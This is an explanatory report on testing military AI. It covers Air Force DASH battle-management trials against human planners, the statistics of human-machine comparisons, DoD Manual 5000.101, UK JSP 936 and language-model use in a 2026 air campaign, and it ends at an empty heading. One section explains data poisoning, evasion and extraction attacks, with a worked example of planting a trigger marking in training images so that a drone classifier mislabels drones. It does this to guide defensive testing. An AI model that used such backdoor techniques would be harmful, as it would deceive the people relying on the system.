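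### Why a service might resist a comparison

General Mark Welsh, then the Air Force's chief of staff, called the proposed test a "silly exercise" and said that the F-35 was never meant to replace the A-10. POGO replies that the Air Force had named the F-35 as the replacement from the start. Because the service had already chosen the F-35A, the test could only have confirmed its plan or given Congress a reason to block it.

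There are also good reasons to be reluctant to run comparative tests. The flights use money and range time that testers could spend on the new system. Sandboxx's *F-35 versus A-10 showdown revived as new documents come to light* quotes DOT&E itself describing "two very different aircraft", and a test of one shared mission leaves out the missions that only one of them can do.

These reasons do not explain the delay. Defense Daily reports that DOT&E's director hoped to deliver the comparison by the end of 2019, but the final report is dated February 2022, and POGO had to sue to get it. In 2023, when Congress was about to let the Air Force retire 42 A-10s, a POGO staff member discussed the aircraft with more than 20 congressional offices and met nobody who had seen the report.

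### Software and people plan the same battle

The Air Force has been much more willing to compare its staff with planning software. Since 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle management is the work of deciding which aircraft, weapons and sensors to send where, and companies and Air Force programmers write tools for one part of it. Military crews then tackle simulated problems with and without the tools. The result is usually a "course of action", a sequence of steps for carrying out the commander's intent.

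The first round, in April 2025, concerned which actions were possible and permissible against a given target or other object. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the official results. Crews with the software decided seven times faster, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people. Crews worked through one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it, so some of the gain may have come from practice. If half the crews had used the software first, testers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

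In the second round, in July, the tools matched weapons to targets. Published figures put them between 16 and 400 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said in September 2025 that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The ratio of those times is 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared plans per second and arrived at 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave a figure of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

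These ratios measure how fast plans were produced, but a commander also has to wait for someone to check them. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each of ten plans, the total time rises from eight seconds to just over five minutes, which is still about three times faster than the human staff. At 95 seconds per plan, the total is about the same as the staff's.

Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", so they had to be checked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of an official release from a few days earlier. Ohlund, too, had said that software and people made errors at similar rates. The two officers' statements are compatible, because producing many more plans at the same error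 rate produces many more bad ones. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, a set of ten plans contains three bad ones on average, and a set of three contains about one.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could read. Misunderstanding a problem can make all 300 of its solutions wrong, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 6,000.

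### The 97 and 48 per cent figures

In the third round, in September 2025, tools from six companies and an Air Force team competed with American, Canadian and British personnel at writing complete courses of action. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

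Ohlund explained several limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers put the crews under pressure and chose problems outside their normal training, including the defence of a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which people partly forgot under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text so that its software could use them.

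A real war might well bring unfamiliar problems and tired staff, so this is a legitimate test of one situation. But the 48 per cent is not a baseline for experienced planners at their own desks. The 97 per cent also includes work the company's people did in advance, and a fair account of the time saved would count the hours they spent on it.

Reporting only the best tool also exaggerates its quality. If seven tools were all truly 80 per cent reliable and judges scored 30 independent plans from each, the highest score would average about 89 per cent by luck alone. Luck could not plausibly explain a 49-point gap, but testers should retest the winner on new problems before quoting its score.

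The Air Force, which was promoting the software, judged the plans itself. A stronger design would have outside experts judge plans in a common format, without knowing whether a person or a program had written each one. Two experts could score each plan separately. If they often disagreed about which plans were viable, a precise figure such as 97 per cent would mean little.

The organisers also had no full simulation of weather, and staff announced airfield closures and delays manually. Without that simulation, the high score in the third round is weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mismatch between sensor and weather reported after the second.

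### Later rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three tools from different companies into one workflow, which identified objects, matched capabilities to them and wrote courses of action. A captain who took part said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results.

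Joining tools creates a new testing problem, because an error in an early step can spoil every later one. If three tools were each right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, the chain would be right about 91 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent each, it would be right only 34 per cent of the time. The Air Force's model lists 13 steps for an executable plan, and writing courses of action is one of them.

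Another round took place in July 2026. Researchers again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and this time crews and developers could see performance figures for each trial immediately. Air Combat Command's official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH*, confirms the date in a photograph caption and describes less predictable scenarios in which crews had to weigh trade-offs with no perfect answer. It includes neither times nor the share of viable plans. Such scenarios are more realistic but harder to score, since competent judges may prefer different plans.

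### Choosing a baseline

DASH used more than one kind of comparison. In the second round, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, a release under the Pentagon's new name, the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software. The headline result of the third round compared people alone with software alone, although Ohlund said that none of the tools was a substitute for human planners. Each possible baseline answers a different question:

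| Compare the new system with | Question answered |
|---|---|
| The present system, with its usual staff and tools | Would the military gain by switching? |
| People alone | What does the software contribute to the task? |
| Software alone | Does human review improve the result, and by how much? |
| People using the software | Is it safe to remove the people? |
| The earlier version | Has an update made anything worse? |

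Deciding whether to buy new software usually requires testing it with the people who will use it and comparing the results with those of the system it replaces. People working without software are often an artificial baseline, because no staff works without computers, but that baseline can still help explain why a team does well or badly. Project Maven's developers had trouble judging their recognition models partly because they had no human baseline.

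The comparison also has to be fair to the baseline. If developers spend two weeks adapting software to a type of problem, a crew seeing that type of problem for the first time is at a disadvantage. Giving the crew two weeks of practice would show whether training would have produced much of the same gain.

### A paired test of 100 cases

Suppose that testers give software and a human staff the same 100 planning problems, all unrelated to one another, and that independent judges mark each answer right or wrong. The results of this invented test are:

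| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 70 | 15 |
| Software wrong | 5 | 10 |

The software scores 85 per cent and the people 75. To find out whether the gap could be luck, testers can ignore the 80 problems on which both were right or both were wrong, because those do not favour either side. On the other 20, the software won 15 and the people five. If the two were equally good, each of these problems would be like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

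*p* = 2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04,

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 problems out of 20. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A result this lopsided would arise about one time in 25 if there were no real difference, so it is fair evidence for the software. It does not fix the size of the advantage, which could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 18.5 percentage points.

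If testers had given the software and the people different sets of 100 problems and obtained the same two scores, *p* would have been about 0.08. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because neither side can benefit from getting easier problems. The F-35A comparison lost some of this advantage when the team left sorties unmatched.

### Why a team can do worse than its better member

In the invented test, a staff that saw the software's answers and always recognised the better one would get 90 problems right. Suppose instead that the staff accepts the software's answer in 12 of the 15 cases where only the software is right, and keeps its own in two of the five where only the staff is right. It would settle 14 of these 20 disagreements correctly, but the team would score 70 + 12 + 2 = 84, one less than the software alone. To do better than the software, the staff would have to settle at least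 16 of the 20 correctly.

This assumes that the staff never changes an answer when both agree and never repairs one when both are wrong. In practice it may do either. Discussing a poor machine plan sometimes leads to a good one, and automation bias may lead a crew to drop a sound plan of its own. Reviewing many options also takes time that the crew could have spent thinking about the problem.

People using a more reliable program can therefore make more errors than people using a less reliable one. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of an expert session at a conference in Seoul, compares software that is 95 per cent reliable with software that is 90 per cent reliable. Suppose that users catch and correct one in ten of the first program's errors, because its mistakes look convincing, but six in ten of the second's. Users of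 the first program will then be right 95.5 per cent of the time, and users of the second 96 per cent.

Helmer and colleagues add that testers seldom check whether people can correct the machine, as the Army had assumed Patriot crews would. Testers also often ignore the opposite case, in which a person overrules a correct machine. To measure both, testers can record:

- the share of the software's errors that people corrected
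- the share of its correct answers that people rejected
- the time until the team had a plan it was willing to use
- the crew's workload, and its performance when the software stops working

The practical obstacle is finding enough people. Software can work through thousands of cases, but Helmer and colleagues estimate that most tests of a team can recruit tens of participants at best. Testers can use each crew more efficiently by having it work some problems with the software and some without, in an order that varies between crews. They should also analyse the results by crew, since one weak crew may make most of the errors.

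### When errors have different costs

The 100-case test counts every error equally. Suppose instead that some errors only waste a sortie, while others send an aircraft to attack near friendly troops. The software's 15 errors and the people's 25 might divide as follows:

| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful errors | 11 | 24 |
| Dangerous errors | 4 | 1 |
| Total cost if all errors count as 1 | 15 | 25 |
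| Total cost if a dangerous error counts as 10 | 51 | 34 |

The software performs better when all errors count equally, and worse when a dangerous error counts ten times as much as a wasteful one. The result reverses when that ratio passes 13/3, or about 4.3. Commanders should therefore set the ratio before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that favours the system they already want.

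The reversed verdict depends on only five dangerous errors, and their four-to-one split could easily be due to chance. Testers would learn little from additional routine cases. They would learn more from additional problems in which a dangerous error is possible, such as those with friendly troops close to the target.

The software's speed can also be an advantage, which judges would miss if they marked only tactical quality. If a target will move within ten minutes, a plan that takes 19 minutes to produce is useless, however sound it is.

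### Is it enough to beat people?

There is a good argument that a system should enter service once it does better than the people it would replace. No military demands perfect staff officers, and demanding flawless machines would favour the current method merely because everyone is used to its failures. If software makes 15 errors where people make 25, refusing to use it means accepting ten extra errors, some of which may kill people.

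The argument works best when errors are independent, but copies of one program tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 headquarters face the same kind of problem on the same day. If their human staffs err independently 25 per cent of the time, about 25 headquarters will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 40 will is below one in a thousand. If they all use identical software that errs on 15 per cent of problems, there is a 15 per cent chance that all 100 will get it wrong. The software makes fewer errors on average, but its worst case is much worse, and an enemy who discovers the weakness can try to trigger it.

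Human errors are not fully independent either, because staffs share training, as the Patriot crews did. Shared errors in software are also easier to repair than shared human errors once somebody finds them. In the second DASH round, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the proportion of one company's recommendations that were valid from about 70 to more than 90 per cent. Retraining hundreds of planners would take far longer. The extra risk therefore depends on how quickly users notice a common fault, and on whether some headquarters keep another method that would expose it.

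A lower error rate can still mean more errors when the number of tasks grows. If software lets a staff handle five times as many tasks, the error rate has to fall to a fifth of its previous level to keep the number of errors constant. The additional useful work may justify more errors in total, but comparing only the error rates hides that choice.

Machines may also make different kinds of mistakes than people do. An experienced officer knows what a tired lieutenant tends to forget and checks for it, but may not expect a program that handles fuel and timing perfectly to select a sensor that cannot see through cloud. Review procedures that catch most human mistakes could miss many of these errors, so testers cannot assume that existing safeguards will work equally well.

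Doing better than people is therefore enough where mistakes are minor, varied and easy to reverse, as in a first draft that a planner will rewrite. Where one mistake could kill friendly troops or spread across a whole force, the software should also meet a separate limit on dangerous errors. Checking that limit takes more test cases than comparing the software with people, because even a hundred cases without a dangerous error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent.

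## The Pentagon manual that widened the tests for AI

In December 2024 DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) on the operational and live-fire testing of systems that contain AI. It covers several problems from the earlier cases, including test images that are too similar to the training images, crews who are not tested together with the software, and models that change after testing. It applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems however the Pentagon buys them, including those in secret programmes. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for software and cyber security, manuals like this one set out what programmes have to do, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

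A hypothetical drone detector illustrates the procedure. A radar at an air base picks up moving objects, a camera turns towards them, and a learned classifier labels each one as a drone, a bird, a crewed aircraft or something else. An operator sees the label and decides whether to jam the drone's radio link. The Pentagon wants such equipment quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals of counter-drone weapons.

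### The test plan and its four sets of data

The programme starts by writing a test strategy. It has to choose measures such as precision and recall, explain how the tests will use crews and simulations, and plan how to monitor the detector in service. It also attaches a data card, which records where the images came from and how people labelled them, and a model card, which describes what the model is for and where it performs badly. This one might include a warning that developers trained the detector only on daylight images.

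The manual divides the data into four sets:

| Dataset | Use for the drone detector | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjust the model's weights | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Choose settings, such as how long to train | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measure what the finished model can do | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Estimate how it would do in operations | Testers only |

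The validation images come from the same population as the training images, and the test images may too. A detector could therefore do well on the first three sets without ever processing an image taken in fog. The European Defence Agency describes this as a common problem, because developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets. The independent set has to represent the conditions of use. It must contain new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones, allow for faulty inputs, and share no items with the other three sets.

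A test can meet that last condition and still be hardly independent. For example, developers might train on the odd-numbered frames of a drone video while testers use the even-numbered ones, so the two sets have no frame in common. Testers should keep all the footage from a flight, and preferably from a site, in only one of the two sets.

A secret test set can also lose its value without anyone leaking an image. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of the classifier, each of which would find 90 per cent of drones in the long run. Testers score every version on the same 400 drone images and report only the score. If the versions make independent errors, the best score will average about 93 per cent by luck. Choosing the best of several planning tools inflates a score in the same way. Testers can limit the effect by restricting the number of attempts and adding new images. The manual allows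 the independent set to grow and requires the test strategy to describe how staff will maintain the set.

Testers need to see the training data to check whether datasets overlap. Seif and colleagues argue that many research methods for testing AI are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. The manual therefore makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations must also help write the rights to this material into the contract. If the contract for the drone detector covers only the finished product, the company may later refuse to hand over its images or charge heavily for them.

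### Two measures of whether a test is adequate

Testers have to define criteria for deciding whether they have tested enough. The manual gives two examples of possible measures, how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the operational environment, but no formula for either.

One simple option is to sort the images by condition and compare the shares:

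distance = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of condition *i* in the two datasets. The distance is the proportion of images that someone would have to replace to make the two mixtures match. It is 0 per cent for identical mixtures and 100 per cent for datasets with no condition in common. The table compares three possible test sets for the drone detector:

| Invented condition | Training | Test A | Test B | Test C | Expected use |
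|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 70% | 70% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Birds nearby | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| City skyline | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Fog | 0% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Distance from training | – | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Distance from expected use | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0% | – |

Test A repeats the training conditions, so it is likely to overstate the detector's performance. Test B differs most from the training data, but more than half its images show fog, so it resembles the base even less than Test A does. It would be useful as a stress test but would predict performance at the base poorly. Test C is the best single choice for that prediction, though a tester who considered only difference from the training data would have chosen Test B.

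These distances ignore combinations, such as birds in fog. The manual's second measure covers them because it is based on interactions between features that occur in the operational environment but are missing from the data. It resembles the coverage measure for image models. Both of the manual's measures depend on a forecast of conditions at the base. If planners forget that gulls arrive in spring, a test set can match their forecast perfectly and still be inadequate.

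The manual sets no pass mark for either measure. A single figure would not suit every system, but without one, a programme under pressure could choose a mark that its data already meet. Testers can reduce this risk by fixing the mark in the test strategy before they collect the data.

### From the model to the crew

The manual requires testing the model as part of the whole system, with separate tests of the model optional. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a presentation by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), similarly divides testing into four layers: the model, its integration with other equipment, its effect on the people who use it, and its performance in realistic missions.

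Putting a model into equipment can change how the model behaves. The drone classifier may be too large for the small computer on the camera mast, so engineers compress it by rounding each weight to one of 256 values. Most answers stay the same, but the top label can change when "bird" and "drone" have nearly equal scores. The manual requires testers to consider such effects. It also notes that training can produce different models from the same data, so a test result applies only to the trained model that was tested.

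CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with its operational performance. Suppose a drone approaches a base at 20 metres per second and the operator needs 30 seconds to check the classifier's label and jam the drone. The classifier then has to recognise the drone at least 600 metres away. If it labels 70 per cent of drones correctly by that distance and 95 per cent eventually, its recall is 95 per cent, but the operator can stop at most 70 per cent of drones in time.

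To assess how the system works with its crew, testers using the manual have to evaluate how often it does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They also examine whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. In the manual, "workload" means the amount of work the system can handle. Testers assess strain on the crew separately, using cognitive and physiological assessments.

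Testers could measure prediction by pausing recordings before the label appears and asking operators whether the classifier will be right. The results from 200 recordings might look like this:

| | Operators expected it to be right | Operators expected it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 155 | 5 |
| Classifier wrong | 32 | 8 |

The classifier classified 80 per cent of the recordings correctly, but the operators predicted only eight of its 40 failures. Like the Patriot crews, they would probably trust it when they shouldn't. If most of the 32 failures they missed involved gulls or low sun, instructors could teach crews to check those cases by eye, and testers could repeat the exercise to see whether the training worked.

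### Attacks on the data and the model

The manual extends live-fire testing from munitions to attacks on the software and its data. It names four kinds:

- *Data poisoning* is tampering with the data that people use to train or test a model.
- *Evasion* is deceiving the finished model, for example with a drone shaped like a bird.
- *Interrogation* is learning about the model by querying it. An enemy could fly cheap drones past the base and watch which ones the crew jams.
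- *Extraction* usually means, among security researchers, copying a model or recovering its training data. The manual's own definition is looser and covers retrieving information from data with AI.

Poisoning is hard to find with an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose someone adds 200 pictures of drones with a white band around the body to a training set of 50,000 images and labels them all "bird". They make up only 0.4 per cent of the data, so the classifier performs normally on drones without the band. Only the attacker knows which marking to test, so the independent test set may contain no drones with white bands. If so, the test score will not reveal the problem, however many images the set contains.

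Testers therefore need to inspect the training data as well as the model's answers. They could trace where each batch of images came from and have a second team relabel a random sample. A sample of 1,000 images would include about four poisoned ones on average, and a careful reviewer might dismiss those as labelling mistakes. Relabelling every image from a new or doubtful supplier would give testers a better chance of noticing the pattern.

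As with camouflage, evasion testing needs a team that plays the enemy and adapts between rounds. If testers use a fixed set of disguised drones, developers can train the classifier to recognise those disguises without making it more robust to others. The manual requires evasion tests but does not specify the number of rounds or the team's budget, both of which affect how demanding the tests are.

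### When to test again

Under the manual, testing continues after the system enters service. Before then, the programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger more testing. The test strategy must list the measures that staff will need to recheck because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat. Test plans must state when and how often developers will retrain the model and which regression tests they will repeat. Test organisations must also support monitoring in service and allow timely detection of *data drift*, a gradual change in the model's inputs.

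The manual leaves the choice of triggers to each programme. The team responsible for the drone detector might choose these:

| Invented trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New camera or computer | Repeat the independent test on the new equipment |
| Retrained model | Repeat all earlier tests and add tests for the intended improvement |
| Distance of more than 20% between recent images and the independent set | Label and test a sample from the new conditions |
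| Eight or more misses in 60 monthly trial flights | Add human lookouts and investigate |
| Reports of a new enemy drone | Test a copy or the closest available substitute |

Retraining should be followed by a full set of tests because a model's average performance can improve while its performance on some targets gets worse. Suppose the old model finds 95 per cent of familiar drones and 40 per cent of a new type, which makes up a fifth of the drones near the base. Its overall recall is 84 per cent. After retraining, it finds 85 per cent of the familiar drones and 90 per cent of the new ones. Overall recall rises to 86 per cent, but the base now misses three times as many familiar drones.

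The team can calculate the distance between recent images and the test set without knowing whether the classifier was right. If a quarter of January's images show snow and the independent set has none, the distance is at least 25 per cent and the trigger works. But this check would miss a new drone against the same sky, because the mix of backgrounds would not have changed.

The monthly flights address part of that problem. Staff fly 60 of their own drones past the base on varied routes and count the misses. If recall is still 95 per cent, they would expect three misses, and would see eight or more in only about 1 per cent of months. If recall has fallen to 80 per cent, they would see eight or more in about 93 per cent of months. These figures assume independent flights, so staff should spread them over the month. The base's own drones may be easier to recognise than the enemy's.

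The manual's possible responses include automatic alerts, disengagement, safer modes and a return to an earlier version of the model. An earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but probably not if snow caused it, because that version wasn't trained on snow either. The base then needs another way to watch the sky while developers collect images and testers repeat their work.

### What the manual leaves out

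The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until procedures for testing them mature. It therefore suits Project Maven's recognition models, but not the language models on Maven's platform or the machine-learning agents that flew the X-62A. It also tells test planners to account for "hallucinations", which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content, although it excludes the systems that usually produce them.

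The exclusion is practical, because an independent test set needs correct answers to score against and a dogfight has no single correct manoeuvre. Rules that nobody knew how to follow might produce a lot of paperwork and little evidence. But the exclusion leaves the manual with the least guidance on the systems that fit the older tests worst. The general laws on operational testing still apply to those systems, without the manual's additional procedures.

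The manual also doesn't require testers to compare a system with the people or equipment it would replace. It does recommend *differential testing*, in which testers give the same inputs to similar implementations and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. This can reveal an error in one of two drone classifiers. But if developers trained both on the same pictures, both may label a bird-shaped drone "bird", and the test would miss the mistake. Differential testing also can't show whether either classifier is better than the guard with binoculars it would replace.

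For other measures of effectiveness, the manual refers readers to the Department of Defense's companion manual on test plans, *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), so a requirement missing here may still appear elsewhere. DOT&E's guidance on realistic testing calls for a baseline only when one is appropriate. A programme that wants a fair comparison would be wise to include it in the test strategy, because the programme needs to measure the guards' performance before the base reassigns them.

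There is good evidence that the manual remains in force, but it does not extend to December 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now named, shows no amendments to the manual and includes changes to other manuals dated as late as 10 July 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and still includes the manual's parent instruction, 5000.98. A later Department of War testing instruction also refers staff to 5000.98. Even while in force, the manual does not guarantee that a system will be tested, because DOT&E can approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees and officials can sometimes waive test requirements.

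### How other guidance fills the gaps

The Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing of AI followed on 27 February 2025. It comes from the department's research and engineering side and gives practical advice for the period before operational testing, such as how to divide data and compare new inputs with old ones. The same office says on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools are still emerging and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively. The team building the drone detector could use the guidebook to find faults early, but would still need the separate data and realistic trials with crews described in the manual.

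Britain's rules are broader. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, covers reinforcement learning for autonomous systems and command and control. It also covers language models, but not low-risk uses of common office tools. Its cover note describes many of the requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how to comply.

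JSP 936 comes closer than the American manual to requiring a comparison. When AI supplements or replaces software or human decisions, staff must consider whether the existing performance targets remain acceptable. If they do, the developers may try to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent". They may also argue that it carries no more risk than the system it replaces.

But staff can follow this rule without a side-by-side trial, and a target may differ from what people actually achieve. If the official target for guards is to spot 70 per cent of drones and they really spot 80, a detector that finds 75 per cent meets the target and leaves the base worse protected. An overall comparison can also hide a weakness. Suppose that one day in ten is foggy:

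| Invented conditions | Guards | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, 90% of days | 82% | 96% |
| Fog, 10% of days | 60% | 40% |
| Overall | 79.8% | 90.4% |

The detector does better overall, but guards who can hear a drone do better in fog. An enemy who knows this will wait for fog, so the base should keep the guards for foggy days.

British terminology for data differs slightly. Developers use "test data" to decide when they have trained a model enough, and a separate team uses "verification data" to check the model. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends collecting verification data separately from the training data where possible, which would prevent the problem of nearly identical video frames. Testers must also show that a system behaves safely when it receives inputs outside its approved operating conditions. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour.

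The UK Ministry of Defence's newer *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, puts more emphasis on speed and says that some software may need updates within minutes or hours. It says that AI and autonomy challenge established testing. Realistic live testing of complex, connected systems in Britain is, it says, neither practical nor affordable, and satellites can watch the trials. It proposes testing systems throughout their lives with a combination of simulations, ranges and data from exercises or operations.

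At that pace, staff would need automated regression tests, which the American manual also requires as far as possible. Human trials can't be repeated every hour, so the ministry would have to decide in advance which updates are small enough to skip them. The ministry also wants testers to move "from testing performance to coaching it". That could help developers correct faults sooner, as the Patriot case suggests they should. But a tester who helps to improve a model has a stake in its success, and each detailed hint to developers makes the test data less independent. The ministry could use one team to coach developers and another, with its own data, to advise on whether to field the system.

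Experts from rival countries have unofficially agreed on similar ideas. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes nearly two years of discussions among American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, who produced 22 recommended practices in December 2024. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, binds no government. Its most definite rule is that militaries should retest a system before every redeployment to a different operational environment. That rule would have required a new test before Maven's models moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, regardless of the programme's own triggers for retesting.

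Someone still has to decide what counts as a different environment. Moving the drone detector to the other end of the runway could matter more than moving it 500 kilometres, if the shorter move puts a town behind every drone. The distance measure offers one way to decide. The practices also allow a retest to be narrower than the original test, so a team could run a few dozen flights at the new site and expand the test only if the results differed from those at the old one.

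The practices also cover generative AI. For critical decision support and weapon control, they call for limits on its errors that are negligible and clearly specified, though they give no numbers. The main points of difference are:

| | American manual | JSP 936 | The 22 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Official, with exceptions | Official, with some tailoring | Unofficial |
| Reinforcement learning | Excluded | Included | No exclusion |
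| Generative AI | Excluded | Included, except some low-risk tools | Included |
| Comparison with what AI replaces | Not required | Staff must consider existing targets | Not mentioned |
| Move to a new environment | Programme sets triggers | Staff monitor whether the system stays within approved conditions | Retest every time |

The last of the 22 practices invokes the *precautionary principle*, under which states should approach military AI with caution, pause and review until they have more experience with it. This is sensible where a failure could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, but less helpful when the existing method is also dangerous. If guards now miss 20 per cent of drones, delaying a better detector also puts people at risk. The principle sets no standard for how much evidence is enough to end the pause, but comparing the detector with the guards would help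 to set one. The base could also run the detector alongside the guards at first, which would provide the evidence without giving up the existing protection.

### How test results reach the lawyers

Many states review new weapons for compliance with the law of armed conflict. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, including Britain, to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers ask, for instance, whether a force can direct a weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires.

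They cannot answer such questions about a learned component from its design documents alone. The 22 practices therefore recommend designing tests to provide evidence for legal reviews. JSP 936 requires an analysis of which tasks people and AI perform in every mode of operation, partly to support those reviews. The American manual requires test plans to satisfy the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons where it applies.

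Suppose the air base wants to connect its drone detector to a gun. The lawyers would need the rate at which the detector mistakes crewed aircraft for drones, the conditions in which testers measured it, and evidence that an operator can stop the gun in time. If testers see no such mistake in 300 independent passes by crewed aircraft, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At a base with 200 aircraft movements a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean two mistakes a day. That might be tolerable for an alarm that an operator checks, but not for a gun that fires automatically.

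The lawyers could approve the alarm and refuse the automatic gun, or allow the gun only in airspace closed to crewed aircraft. Such restrictions tie legal approval to the operating envelope. A new model, or a move to a base beside a civilian airport, could undermine the evidence behind the approval, so the programme should also have the lawyers review any change that triggers a retest.

Tests cannot settle every legal question in advance. Whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm depends on the military advantage expected and on who is nearby at the time. A commander firing at a drone over a crowded town still has to consider where the rounds and wreckage will fall, even if the classifier has identified the drone correctly.

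## AI agents in command and control: what can still be shown by testing

The Pentagon's manual on testing AI excludes generative AI, but 14 months after it appeared, American planners were using language models in a large air war. They used them through the Maven Smart System, which also displays the output of Maven's image-recognition models. The Pentagon has since announced a network of AI agents to help commanders choose what to do. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work through a task in steps, such as searching a database, running a calculation, saving notes or passing part of the job to another agent. Command and control is the work of directing forces, from understanding the situation to issuing orders.

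### Language models in the Iran campaign

The campaign began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with the help of Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. At the peak, users processed about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes) a day. The platform's language model was Anthropic's Claude, CSIS reports. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that a senior official acknowledged the military had also used the AI model Grok.

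Published accounts disagree about what Claude did. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people decided on targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets.

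The disagreement matters because each role needs a different test. Testers would check a summary for omissions and invented details, compare a ranking with the judgement of experienced targeting officers, and measure the error in coordinates in metres. A good result on one test would be weak evidence of how the system would do on the others.

No results are public for any of them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that his office was diligently testing its algorithms. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the Maven platform, declined to comment on how it performed in the war.

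The number of strikes measures pace, so it cannot fill the gap. On the first day, a missile killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab. Defense One reports that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary finding, the building was part of a neighbouring military base until a fence separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. None of these accounts establishes whether a language model handled the outdated record of the building. But a model that summarised that record faithfully would have passed a test of its summaries, so testers also need to examine the data the model receives.

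US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Spending 30 minutes rechecking each one that day would have taken more than 60 eight-hour shifts. Staff prepare many targets before a war, so they did not have to do all their checking at that pace. The time they spent checking is not public.

### What the Pentagon has promised for Agent Network

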